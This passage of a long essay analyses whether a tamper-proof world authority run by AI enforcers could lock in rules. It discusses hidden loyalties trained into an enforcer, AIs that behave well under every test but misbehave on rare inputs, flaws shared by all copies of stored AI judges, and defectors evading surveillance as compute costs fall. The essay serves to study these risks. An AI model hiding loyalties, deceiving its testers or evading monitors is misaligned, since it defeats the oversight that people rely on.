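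Building the system offers much better opportunities to cheat. Assadi cites the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write programs that look innocent to expert readers but secretly misbehave. The 2015 contest used a disarmament scenario developed with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers. The program was supposed to compare an object with a real warhead and answer only "yes" or "no", so that inspectors learned no secrets. The winning program could change how much of the measurement it analysed, which let it accept objects containing very little nuclear material. A country using it could have got credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its warheads.

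Assadi cites a reply from the AI governance researcher Lennart Heim, who says the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows formal proofs of what a program does, though the two sides could still misinterpret what they had proved. The contest also involved ordinary code, which people can read. Because a trained AI is far harder to read, Assadi doubts the common claim that advanced AIs could win each other's trust just by sharing their code.

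Random selection can protect the hardware. Suppose one side supplies 100 copies of a chip, and the other picks 50 at random to take apart and installs the rest. If a saboteur had rigged five of the chips, the chance that all five escaped examination would be only about 3 percent. But the examiners must be able to recognise a rigged chip, and taking chips apart cannot reveal a hidden loyalty that training has put into every copy of the enforcer's mind. The side with the better AI can probably hide things that the other side cannot find. The enforcer is therefore easiest to trust while the powers are about equally advanced, which may not be for long.

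The parties then have to hand military power to the enforcer. If North disarms first, South can attack before the enforcer is ready, so moving in small steps seems natural. In *AI 2027*, suspicious experts on both sides similarly insist that the new hardware be installed slowly, piece by piece.

Suppose North and South each start with 100 units of military strength and give the enforcer 10 at a time. After one step, each side has 90 and the enforcer has 20. If North then breaks the agreement, it faces a combined 110 from South and the enforcer, so it has little to gain. After four steps, each side has 60 and the enforcer has 80, more than either side.

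On the same figures, if the enforcer is secretly on South's side, North is outmatched 110 to 90 after one step and 140 to 60 after four. North can therefore withdraw fairly safely at the beginning, but very soon it cannot. A government that doubts the enforcer would probably leave during the first few steps, and its rival, knowing this, might hesitate to start. The enforcer solves the commitment problem only by making withdrawal impossible, so the parties have to be sure they can trust it while they are still strong enough to refuse.

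A party might hide some of its forces as a precaution. If it hid a tenth of them, the completed enforcer would be 19 times as strong as its reserve, but a reserve that included nuclear weapons would still be dangerous. Assadi observes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's economic output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because of its nuclear weapons and the artillery it can aim at Seoul. The parties would therefore have to verify disarmament very thoroughly before the enforcer could overrule all of them, and the methods already described for doing this are incomplete.

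The weakest step is therefore inspecting the AI as it is built, because a flaw planted by one side at that stage does nothing until the handover has gone too far to reverse. Nobody has shown that two hostile parties can examine an advanced AI and both be justifiably confident about its goals. If researchers learned how to do this, the remaining steps would look like difficult but fairly familiar diplomacy.

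### Several powers that can stop one another

Rivals might prefer not to create a supreme enforcer. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work Jebari and Adler summarise, thinks that states with weapons of mass destruction would be safer under shared restraints than under a world state. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons. Every state would depend on the arrangement for its security, and no single body would control all the force.

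*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher form of enforcement. They expect that if one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It could begin without a treaty, but the powers could make it safer by agreeing in advance on what would provoke an attack.

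These proposals are a good answer to the fear of concentrated power. A coup or a hidden flaw at the centre could turn a single enforcer against everyone. If several powers can each resist or disable the others, the rest can still oppose anyone who captures one of them.

The powers could also share an off switch for large data centres, but they would have to decide how many votes it takes to use it. Suppose there are ten powers, and each has a 60 percent chance of voting for a justified halt, because some are friends of the offender. Each also has a 10 percent chance in any year of voting for a needless halt. If five votes are enough, the group stops a real danger 83 percent of the time and imposes a needless halt in about one year in 600. If three are enough, it stops a real danger 99 percent of the time but imposes a needless halt in about one year in 14. The lower threshold may well be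 better, since the powers can restart a data centre after a needless halt. However, these figures assume that votes are independent, and allies tend to vote together.

Permanent coordination is difficult because the balance among the powers has to keep holding. Suppose each of the ten powers makes one serious attempt to break free per century. In the formula h = a × m × u, a is then 0.1 per year. If the others miss one attempt in ten (m = 0.1) and cannot reverse one in ten of those they miss (u = 0.1), h is 0.001 per year, and the arrangement lasts 1,000 years on average. With more powers, the whole system is harder to capture, but there are also more armed members that might defect.

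Deterrence of this kind also does not prevent enough. The powers watch for a sudden bid for dominance, but competitive selection can proceed without one, as each country lets its employers use digital workers who have slightly less leisure than those in neighbouring countries. No government would bomb a data centre over that. To stop it, the powers would have to agree on economic rules and enforce them inside one another's borders, which would mean building much of the authority they hoped to avoid.

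### One power imposing order

If one power became strong enough, it would not need the others' consent. The main route to conquest that Assadi describes is uneven economic growth. He says that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent to something like 95 percent. But the second jump is much larger than the first. Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, which would take a country from 15 percent to about 76 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a relative increase of more than 100-fold.

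Faster AI progress could conceivably produce that, but the leader would also have to stay ahead while others copied its methods, and Assadi points out that several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time. Wealth alone may not be enough. He suggests that a coalition with 5 percent of world output could still have considerable leverage over the rest if it had nuclear weapons. A conqueror would probably need a way to block or disable those weapons, and rivals who saw it coming would have a reason to strike first. The commitment problem applies here too, because the leader cannot credibly promise to treat rivals gently once they can no longer resist.

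Some scholars expect unification without conquest. Jebari and Adler argue that several leading theories of international relations predict some kind of world system of governance. Alexander Wendt, who proposed one of these theories, thinks a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years. In his view, people and states want others to recognise them as equals with a right to that standing, and only a world state can guarantee the right. Fearon's model leaves out this reason for states to want a common authority. Wendt's forecast is weak because there has never been a world state from which to learn how one forms. It also concerns institutions that could be much looser than the authority considered here.

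### The politics of pacing in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

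The AI companies' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They might all prefer that everyone slow down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. Better verification would help because a company could make its own slowdown conditional on seeing the others slow down.

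In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would also require risk assessments and audits and set "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

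Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, and has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. This is how a company worried about its rivals would behave, accepting a long delay if everyone must observe it but only a much shorter one if it acts alone.

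Critics doubt that a company in the race should design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators. He argues that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators invited in by a company have no such backing. This is a fair criticism of the voluntary steps. It applies less to the November proposals, which would become law, but those have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

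In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, as Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

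The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents had rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow it. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

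Such a channel carries only what the sender chooses to reveal, so it does little to solve the problem of private information and nothing to solve the problem of commitment. It could still stop one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but took 24 more years to sign the missile treaty that let each side's inspectors into the other's bases. Even that treaty allowed either country to withdraw on six months' notice.

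## Tamper-proof institutions: keeping rules unchanged

The fourth premise is that a permanent authority can keep its rules unchanged. Unlike a treaty, such an authority would need rules that no party can abandon or quietly rewrite.

"Tamper-proof" could mean four things. An example is a rule that no company may run more than a million copies of one mind. The text is safe if the same words or code still exist in 10,000 years. The interpretation is safe if "copy" still covers what the founders meant, even after engineers build minds that share a memory or divide every morning. The amendment procedure is safe if nobody can raise the limit except in the way the founders allowed. Obedience is safe if enforcers still shut down a company that runs three million copies.

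Engineers are very good at protecting text, but a theft in 2016 showed that protecting the text of an institution's rules may not be enough to keep the rules unchanged.

### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was an investment fund meant to run without managers. A program held its money on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. Each new block of entries contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous block, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later fingerprints.

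An investor who wanted to leave the fund could call a function named "split", which paid out that investor's share. In June 2016 an attacker abused this function. Ethereum's co-founder Buterin explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker called it again from inside the first call, and so collected the same share many times in a single transaction. The code ran exactly as written, and according to LexBlog the attacker took about a third of the money the fund had raised.

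Ethereum's design makes transactions irreversible, and no one had the authority to return the money, as Fortune (2016) reported. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the system's development, did not claim it either. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote that no single body could decide, and turned to the community. The developers' remedy was a "hard fork", new software that the old software would not recognise as valid.

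On 20 July, the new software moved about 12 million units of Ethereum's currency into an account that refunded the investors. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85 percent of miners, the people whose computers add new blocks, accepted the change. Six days later, *Onward from the Hard Fork* (Buterin, 2016) announced that the foundation was committing its resources to the altered ledger.

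A minority kept running the old software. In their declaration of independence, published by Ethereum Classic, they defend the original ledger as "absolute truth". By September 2016 that ledger's currency was worth $119 million, and the thief still controlled about 5 percent of it. Fortune also reports the dissenters' complaint that some influential supporters of the fork had put their own money into The DAO.

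The text survived, and both groups still had every entry from before the fork, including the record of the theft. The rule failed because most of the people running the machines stopped obeying it, which they could do by installing a different program, without breaking any code. People also disagreed about what the investors had agreed to. The investors thought it was a fund, while the attacker could say it was the code, and there was no amendment procedure to settle the matter.

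A split like this would do far more damage to a world authority. Two ledgers can exist side by side, but if 15 percent of an enforcement force rejected a change and kept its weapons, the world would again have two rival powers, and competitive selection could resume.

### Copies that outvote mistakes

Protecting the text itself is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose each stored copy of the rules has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others. Once a year, the authority compares the copies and overwrites any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two go bad in the same year, and the chance of that is

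3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three have to go bad together, which happens about once in 100,000 years. Each further pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold.

| Copies | Chance per year that the majority is wrong | Chance of losing the text within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | almost certain |
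| 7 | 1 in 3 million | 29 percent |
| 9 | 1 in 80 million | about 1 percent |

Fifteen copies would give slightly better than even odds over a trillion years, but only if they are repaired every year. Without repairs, half the copies would be bad after about 70 years, and adding more would not help.

Engineers call this digital error correction, and they have methods that need less storage than keeping whole copies. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a theorem that a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error in a long message arbitrarily small. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by doing each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of machines needed for each step grows very slowly with the length of the calculation. On the figures above, a calculation a thousand times longer needs only about four more.

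These methods protect against small, random faults in digital data, such as a worn-out disk or a stray particle that flips a bit. Keeping the copies far apart also protects them against fires and earthquakes. But the arithmetic holds only if the faults are independent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a faulty software update spoils every copy, the yearly risk is at least 1 in 1,000, however many copies the authority keeps. Error correction also does not detect forged amendments. If someone manages to enter new rules in most of the copies, the next repair will spread them to the rest.

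Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that error correction could preserve an institution's values almost perfectly, and regards this as a danger. It cites North Korea, where each new leader brought some variation despite efforts to keep the regime the same. A digital ruler would not vary in this way, so the group suggests introducing random errors into such a system. The errors would probably also make the system worse at its work, which people would welcome if it were a tyrant but not if they wanted to keep it.

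### Stored minds as judges

A rule can be preserved word for word and still not settle a new case. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, which still influences the world although nobody can ask the people who wrote it about moral problems that later technology created. They suggest storing whole minds to consult, either emulated people or AI systems that have studied the rules and what the founders wanted.

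Suppose that after 5,000 years a company builds one huge mind that holds three million conversations at once, with a separate memory for each. The founders never considered whether this is one mind or three million copies. The authority would start a stored judge from its original state, explain the case and ask for a ruling. Because the judge was in storage, its views would not have changed over the 5,000 years.

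But it would have to learn a great deal before it could understand the question, and how it learned might affect the answer. The authority could therefore start many copies, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others. A majority vote removes most of the remaining random differences. If each of nine judges has an independent 10 percent chance of ruling wrongly, the majority is wrong in about 9 cases in 10,000.

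Finnveden and colleagues describe three signs that learning has changed a judge's values:

- its conclusion plainly contradicts something the original judge clearly stated
- a less informed copy, given a fair summary of that conclusion, is confident that it breaks a rule it never wanted broken
- the ruling depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments

The authority would reset ordinary enforcers to a tested state, as Shulman proposed, but only as often as their work allowed, since many need to remember recent events. Where a job needs long experience, as research does, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new design. Enforcers would only need to intend to do what the central judges wanted, not understand the rules completely, because they would then ask when they were unsure. That intention is simpler to test for than a whole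 system of values.

A system reset to an earlier state no longer fits the world around it, which is why a separate proposal by Formation Research lists restarts among the ways to end an unwanted lock-in. The authority would instead use resets to preserve itself. To keep its judges both unchanged and competent, it would have to teach them thousands of years of history for each important case, and whoever chose what to teach them would have a lot of influence over the ruling. Using many different briefings reduces this influence, but only if the same people don't prepare them all.

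Tests before a reset can also miss bad behavior, because an AI could behave well on every input its testers can produce and badly on one they cannot. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a very large number's factors, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check once someone supplies them. The paper suggests supervising a system whenever it receives an input of this kind, and looking inside it for signs of dishonesty.

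### An error that every copy shares

Voting removes mistakes that differ from copy to copy, and resets remove mistakes that build up with experience, but neither removes a flaw in the original mind.

Suppose the rules guarantee digital workers real leisure, and a company proposes to replace each hour of music with one second of intense contentment. It argues that the second is worth more to the worker than the hour. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a weakness in how the stored judge thinks about time and value. Every copy of the judge has this weakness, so even the less informed copies accept the argument, whatever the order of the briefing. The rule no longer protects leisure, even though its text is intact and nobody has bribed or altered a judge.

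If one case in 100 contains an argument that exploits a flaw in the judge's basic design, the court will get at least one case in 100 wrong, however many copies of the judge vote. Suppose that one case a year bears on the authority's basic limits on competition (a = 1), and that a shared flaw misleads the whole court in one such case in 10,000 (m = 1/10,000). If the authority later corrected 99 in 100 of these mistakes (u = 1/100), h = a × m × u would be one in a million, and the authority would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. But it would normally check a ruling by asking the same judges again, and they would give the same wrong answer. If it corrected none, it would last only about 10,000 years on average.

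Finnveden replies that the need for elaborate checks depends on how an AI stores its goals. If designers could keep the goals in a separate file, learning new facts would not change them, and error correction could preserve the file with little need for resets and votes. Humans, however, seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and *AGI and Lock-in* allows that AGI may be similar. In that case individual minds might drift, and the checks only have to ensure that the institution would notice and correct the drift.

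This is a reasonable answer to the worry that individual minds will change, but it does much less to address a shared error of reasoning, which would be a problem even if goals were stored in a separate file. For example, a judge that wants to protect leisure can still be wrong about whether one second of contentment counts.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more drastic remedy for an institution that fears such arguments. The institution could settle any troubling case by choosing an option that is clearly not catastrophic, train simple AI systems to recognise the argument, and keep everyone away from it. It could also stop philosophy, or even technological progress, so that new kinds of case rarely came up. But a filter has to recognise bad arguments that the judges find convincing, and it is hard to see who would train it to do that. A very broad ban avoids this problem, but only by blocking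 good arguments too. Banning philosophy while continuing to invent things would also be difficult, because a new kind of mind, for example, immediately raises the question of how the old rules apply to it.

A less demanding precaution would be to store judges of several quite different designs, so that an argument that fooled one might not fool the others. These judges would also disagree more often about what the founders meant, so the authority would need a rule for settling their disagreements.

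### An AGI that enforces a constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill combines these ideas with enforcement in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a single dominant power or coalition that wants to keep a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives the AGI the power to do this, either by letting it run the country or by building all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their aims have stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

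This design addresses the weakness that The DAO exposed, which was that Ethereum's rules depended on miners who could install other software whenever enough of them wanted to. MacAskill's police and soldiers are machines whose goal is to uphold the constitution, and part of their job is to stop anyone from building machines without that goal. Their obedience depends on whether their builders succeeded in giving them that goal, and MacAskill assumes for the sake of argument that the builders did.

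He adds that people themselves could become part of the mechanism that keeps rules unchanged. If a regime can design the preferences of new digital minds, and perhaps of children, it can create a population that endorses its rules and will never rebel, so it would hardly need surveillance. This would be a strange success for an authority meant to protect what people value, because it could keep any rule in force by producing people who liked that rule.

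MacAskill thinks two countries could make a binding treaty in much the same way if each could verify the loyalty of the other's military and police AIs. The designers of a joint enforcer face the same unsolved problem. Competition could continue among several such constitutions. In a comment on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises MacAskill's paper, a reader asks whether natural selection would still operate among immortal institutions with conflicting values. It could, unless one of them ruled the world or, as MacAskill also considers, defence was so strong that each could keep what it had.

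The closest existing document is the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its AI model Claude should behave. The essay *The Enlightened Absolutists*, written a week after Anthropic published a revised version in January 2026, objects that the document is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will, and nobody outside the company can hold Anthropic to its principles.

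MacAskill's design would remove the power to rewrite the constitution, but the same AGI would both interpret it and command the forces that enforce it. If a court had no troops, others could ignore it when it made a terrible mistake. An authority could separate the two roles and let enforcers refuse rulings they thought absurd, but it would then rely on their judgement as well as the court's.

### What computer-checked proofs can settle

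The system around the judges includes ordinary software, such as the programs that count votes, compare copies and carry out resets. Programmers can protect these with formal verification. They specify precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A small separate program checks each step of the proof.

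Formally verifying software used to take so much labour that few people attempted it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of a small operating system. It had only about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took around 20 person-years. AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs in days or weeks, so an authority could reasonably require verification for every simple component.

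Verification might well have prevented the theft from The DAO. If its programmers had tried to prove that no investor could withdraw more than their own share, the proof would have failed and led them to the flaw. Verification could not have prevented the fork, because the miners replaced the program instead of exploiting a flaw in it. It also could not certify the stored judges, since nobody knows how to write down precisely what it means to interpret a constitution faithfully.

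Even for simple software, some proofs rest on assumptions about cryptography. To protect its amendment procedure, an authority would have its machines accept a change to the rules only if it carried a valid digital signature. The signer makes the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. To forge a signature, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe would take impossibly long. A proof can show that the machines accept only signed changes, but not that forgery is infeasible, because nobody has proved that these problems are as hard as they seem.

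### The cryptography results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems made several of these beliefs look less certain. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was still under review, and no working systems relied on it. CyberScoop explains that the attack halves the effective strength of HAWK's keys, so they would have to be twice as long to give the same protection.

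On 30 November, Anthropic published results on lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind several of the new American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography. The main result was a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems about structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes them efficient to use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of experts, found that this does not come close to breaking the standards. Breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation, and they are still hopelessly slow.

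The panel considers the result important because of how the difficulty of an attack grows with the size of the problem. Cryptographers prefer problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. If an attack on a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by a number with 78 digits. The new attack is "quasi-polynomial", which means the work grows far more slowly. With n^(log₂ n) steps, for example, the same doubling multiplies the work by only about 130,000. The current standards add strength by using more components of a fixed size, so the finding does not apply to them directly. But the usual response to a better attack is a bigger key, and an authority planning for a million years would want that response to keep working.

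Anthropic found no better way to attack the main lattice systems with ordinary computers, or to attack systems based on unstructured lattices with quantum computers. Some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. The panel agrees that organisations should keep moving to those standards, but expects someone to improve the attack soon.

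A separate set of discoveries affects cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details. American security agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but one of them, the NSA, urged the operators of classified and military networks to switch to post-quantum methods faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to concern only the published lattice work. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the replacement methods are all relatively new.

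The joint statement describes the weaknesses as mathematical and as having always existed. This is a serious problem for a permanent seal, because centuries without a forgery might mean only that nobody had found the flaw yet.

### A seal that can replace itself

The panel recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and making each one quick to replace. Suppose each scheme has a 1 percent chance per decade of being broken. A single permanent scheme would then last about 1,000 years on average. If a valid amendment needed signatures from three different schemes, and the authority replaced any broken scheme by the end of the decade, a forger would have to break all three in the same decade. That would happen about once in 10 million years, so the chance of a successful forgery within a million years would be roughly 10 percent.

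The three schemes might not fail independently, however, because a discovery in one branch of mathematics can weaken a seal built on another. The panel mentions that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve, led to new attacks on structured lattices.

Some seals don't rely on unproved assumptions. Two sites that share a long, random secret key can authenticate messages so that forgery is almost impossible, even with unlimited computing power. But each message uses up part of the key, new keys must be delivered under guard, and anyone who steals the key can forge messages. This method might suit a few hundred fortified sites, but it would be cumbersome for billions of enforcers.

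Any seal that depends on public signatures must therefore be replaceable. Digital currencies now face this problem. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell by more than 10 percent the day after the NSA's warning, and that one analyst described it as a bet on whether developers will upgrade the system before quantum computers arrive. A ledger's signatures can be changed only if most of the people who run it install new software, as most of those running Ethereum did in 2016. A ledger that could not change would eventually be open to forgery by anyone who solved the mathematics behind it.

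Replacing a world authority's signature scheme would give someone a way to change everything else. Whoever installs the new scheme could choose one with a hidden weakness, or keep a copy of the new keys, and then sign any amendments they liked. Verified software could let an update change the signatures but not the rules. But someone would still have to judge whether the new scheme was sound, because no proof could establish that.

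The authority also has to use its old signature to approve the new one while the old one is still secure. Once the old signature is broken, a forger could sign a false replacement just as convincingly, and the machines would need another way to tell the two apart, such as a ruling by the stored judges or keys guarded at many sites. An attacker might also spread a false rumour of a break to rush the authority into a bad choice. Switching quickly is hard. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to replace the cryptography in their own systems and now aim to do it in the first half of 2027.

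An authority that replaced its signatures every 50 years would do so 20,000 times in a million years. It would have an even chance of making every replacement without corruption only if an attacker had at most about a 1 in 29,000 chance of corrupting each one.

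## Whether evasion keeps pace with surveillance

The sixth premise is that the authority's margins hold as capabilities grow, over very long times and distances. Defectors and monitors use much the same technology, so growth could raise or lower m, the chance that the authority misses an attempt to break it. A monitoring system that misses one attempt in a million this century could miss one in ten in the next if defectors improve faster than monitors.

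Evasion may keep pace with surveillance for several reasons. Defection takes fewer and fewer resources, so the authority has to watch ever smaller sites. Its monitors may not understand minds more capable than themselves. Policing also removes the defectors who are easiest to catch, leaving those who are harder to find.

### Shrinking targets

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast the computation needed for a given level of AI ability is falling. They use results from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale, and describe a model's capability C by

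C = k log F + b

where F is the number of operations in its training and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less computation. Ho and colleagues took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a saving of about sixfold each year.

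At that rate, a task that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^22 in five years, since 6^5 is nearly 7,800. If inspectors lost track of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as in the earlier example, those chips could at first complete one such task a month. Five years later, 13 of them could do the same, and all 100,000 could complete thousands a month.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, the central estimate is anything from fourfold to twentyfold, and the full range runs from no saving at all to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, puts the saving between 2023 and 2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A reader's comment on the post objects that this result depends on a few models whose developers used enormous amounts of computation to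 make up for poor algorithms. The choice of rate matters a great deal over five years:

| Yearly saving | Operations needed after five years | H100 time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 | 410 chips for a month |
| 6-fold | 10^22 | 13 chips for a month |
| 16-fold | 10^20 | one chip for three days |
| 60-fold | 10^17 | one chip for six minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, and mostly shows why such rates shouldn't be extended very far. But progress may also have sped up since these estimates were made. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets an outside investigation of Anthropic as showing that its models are improving at least twice as fast as they ever did before AI contributed much to the research. If algorithms alone improved twice as fast, the fall from 10^26 to 10^22 would take two and a half years.

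Laws that rely on the size of training runs already face this problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier but fell below California's threshold for a "frontier model". Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would keep pace for only about 15 months.

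The pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another commenter replied that whether they are bad news depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. That seems right, and nobody can yet say how much that is.

An authority could measure something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability, so a limit on loss would not have distinguished between them. Kaplan also warns that developers who faced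 a limit on pretraining alone might do more of the later training, which brings risks of its own. To last, an authority would have to keep replacing its measures as training methods changed.

Training is also the easiest stage to monitor. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models are about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A single leak could therefore reduce the number of chips an evader needs as much as four or five years of algorithmic progress would.

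### Who gains from better algorithms

The authority gets the same savings as the defectors and starts with far more resources. Suppose the number of sites large enough for a forbidden task grows sixfold each year, while the price of a monitor that can recognise the task falls tenfold, the rate Patel gives for a fixed level of AI ability. The total cost of monitoring then falls by 40 percent a year. The number of sites also cannot exceed the number of machines in existence.

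So cost alone probably would not defeat the authority, but as it neared that ceiling, its targets would become harder to monitor. Barnett thinks that governance based on tracking chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The authority would then have to monitor every home computer, or watch people instead and deal with the resulting false alarms.

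Advances that make defection easier also matter more when a fixed level of capability is enough to cause the harm. A pathogen that could kill most of humanity remains just as deadly when the authority has better software, although better medicine would help. Such advances matter less in competitive copying, where success depends on relative shares. A hidden lineage of digital minds with a billionth of the world's computing power still has a billionth after everyone's algorithms become six times as efficient. It increases its share only if it finds an improvement that the others lack or gives up something that they keep.

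There is also good evidence that small sites benefit less than the sixfold figure suggests. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain by removing improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made the model less than ten times as efficient. They estimate that other improvements in the literature multiply that gain by less than ten, so the total for small models was below 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year over the 11 years.

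Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help large models more than small ones. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which almost all language models now use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small experiments to the scale of frontier models, so their breakdown is rough.

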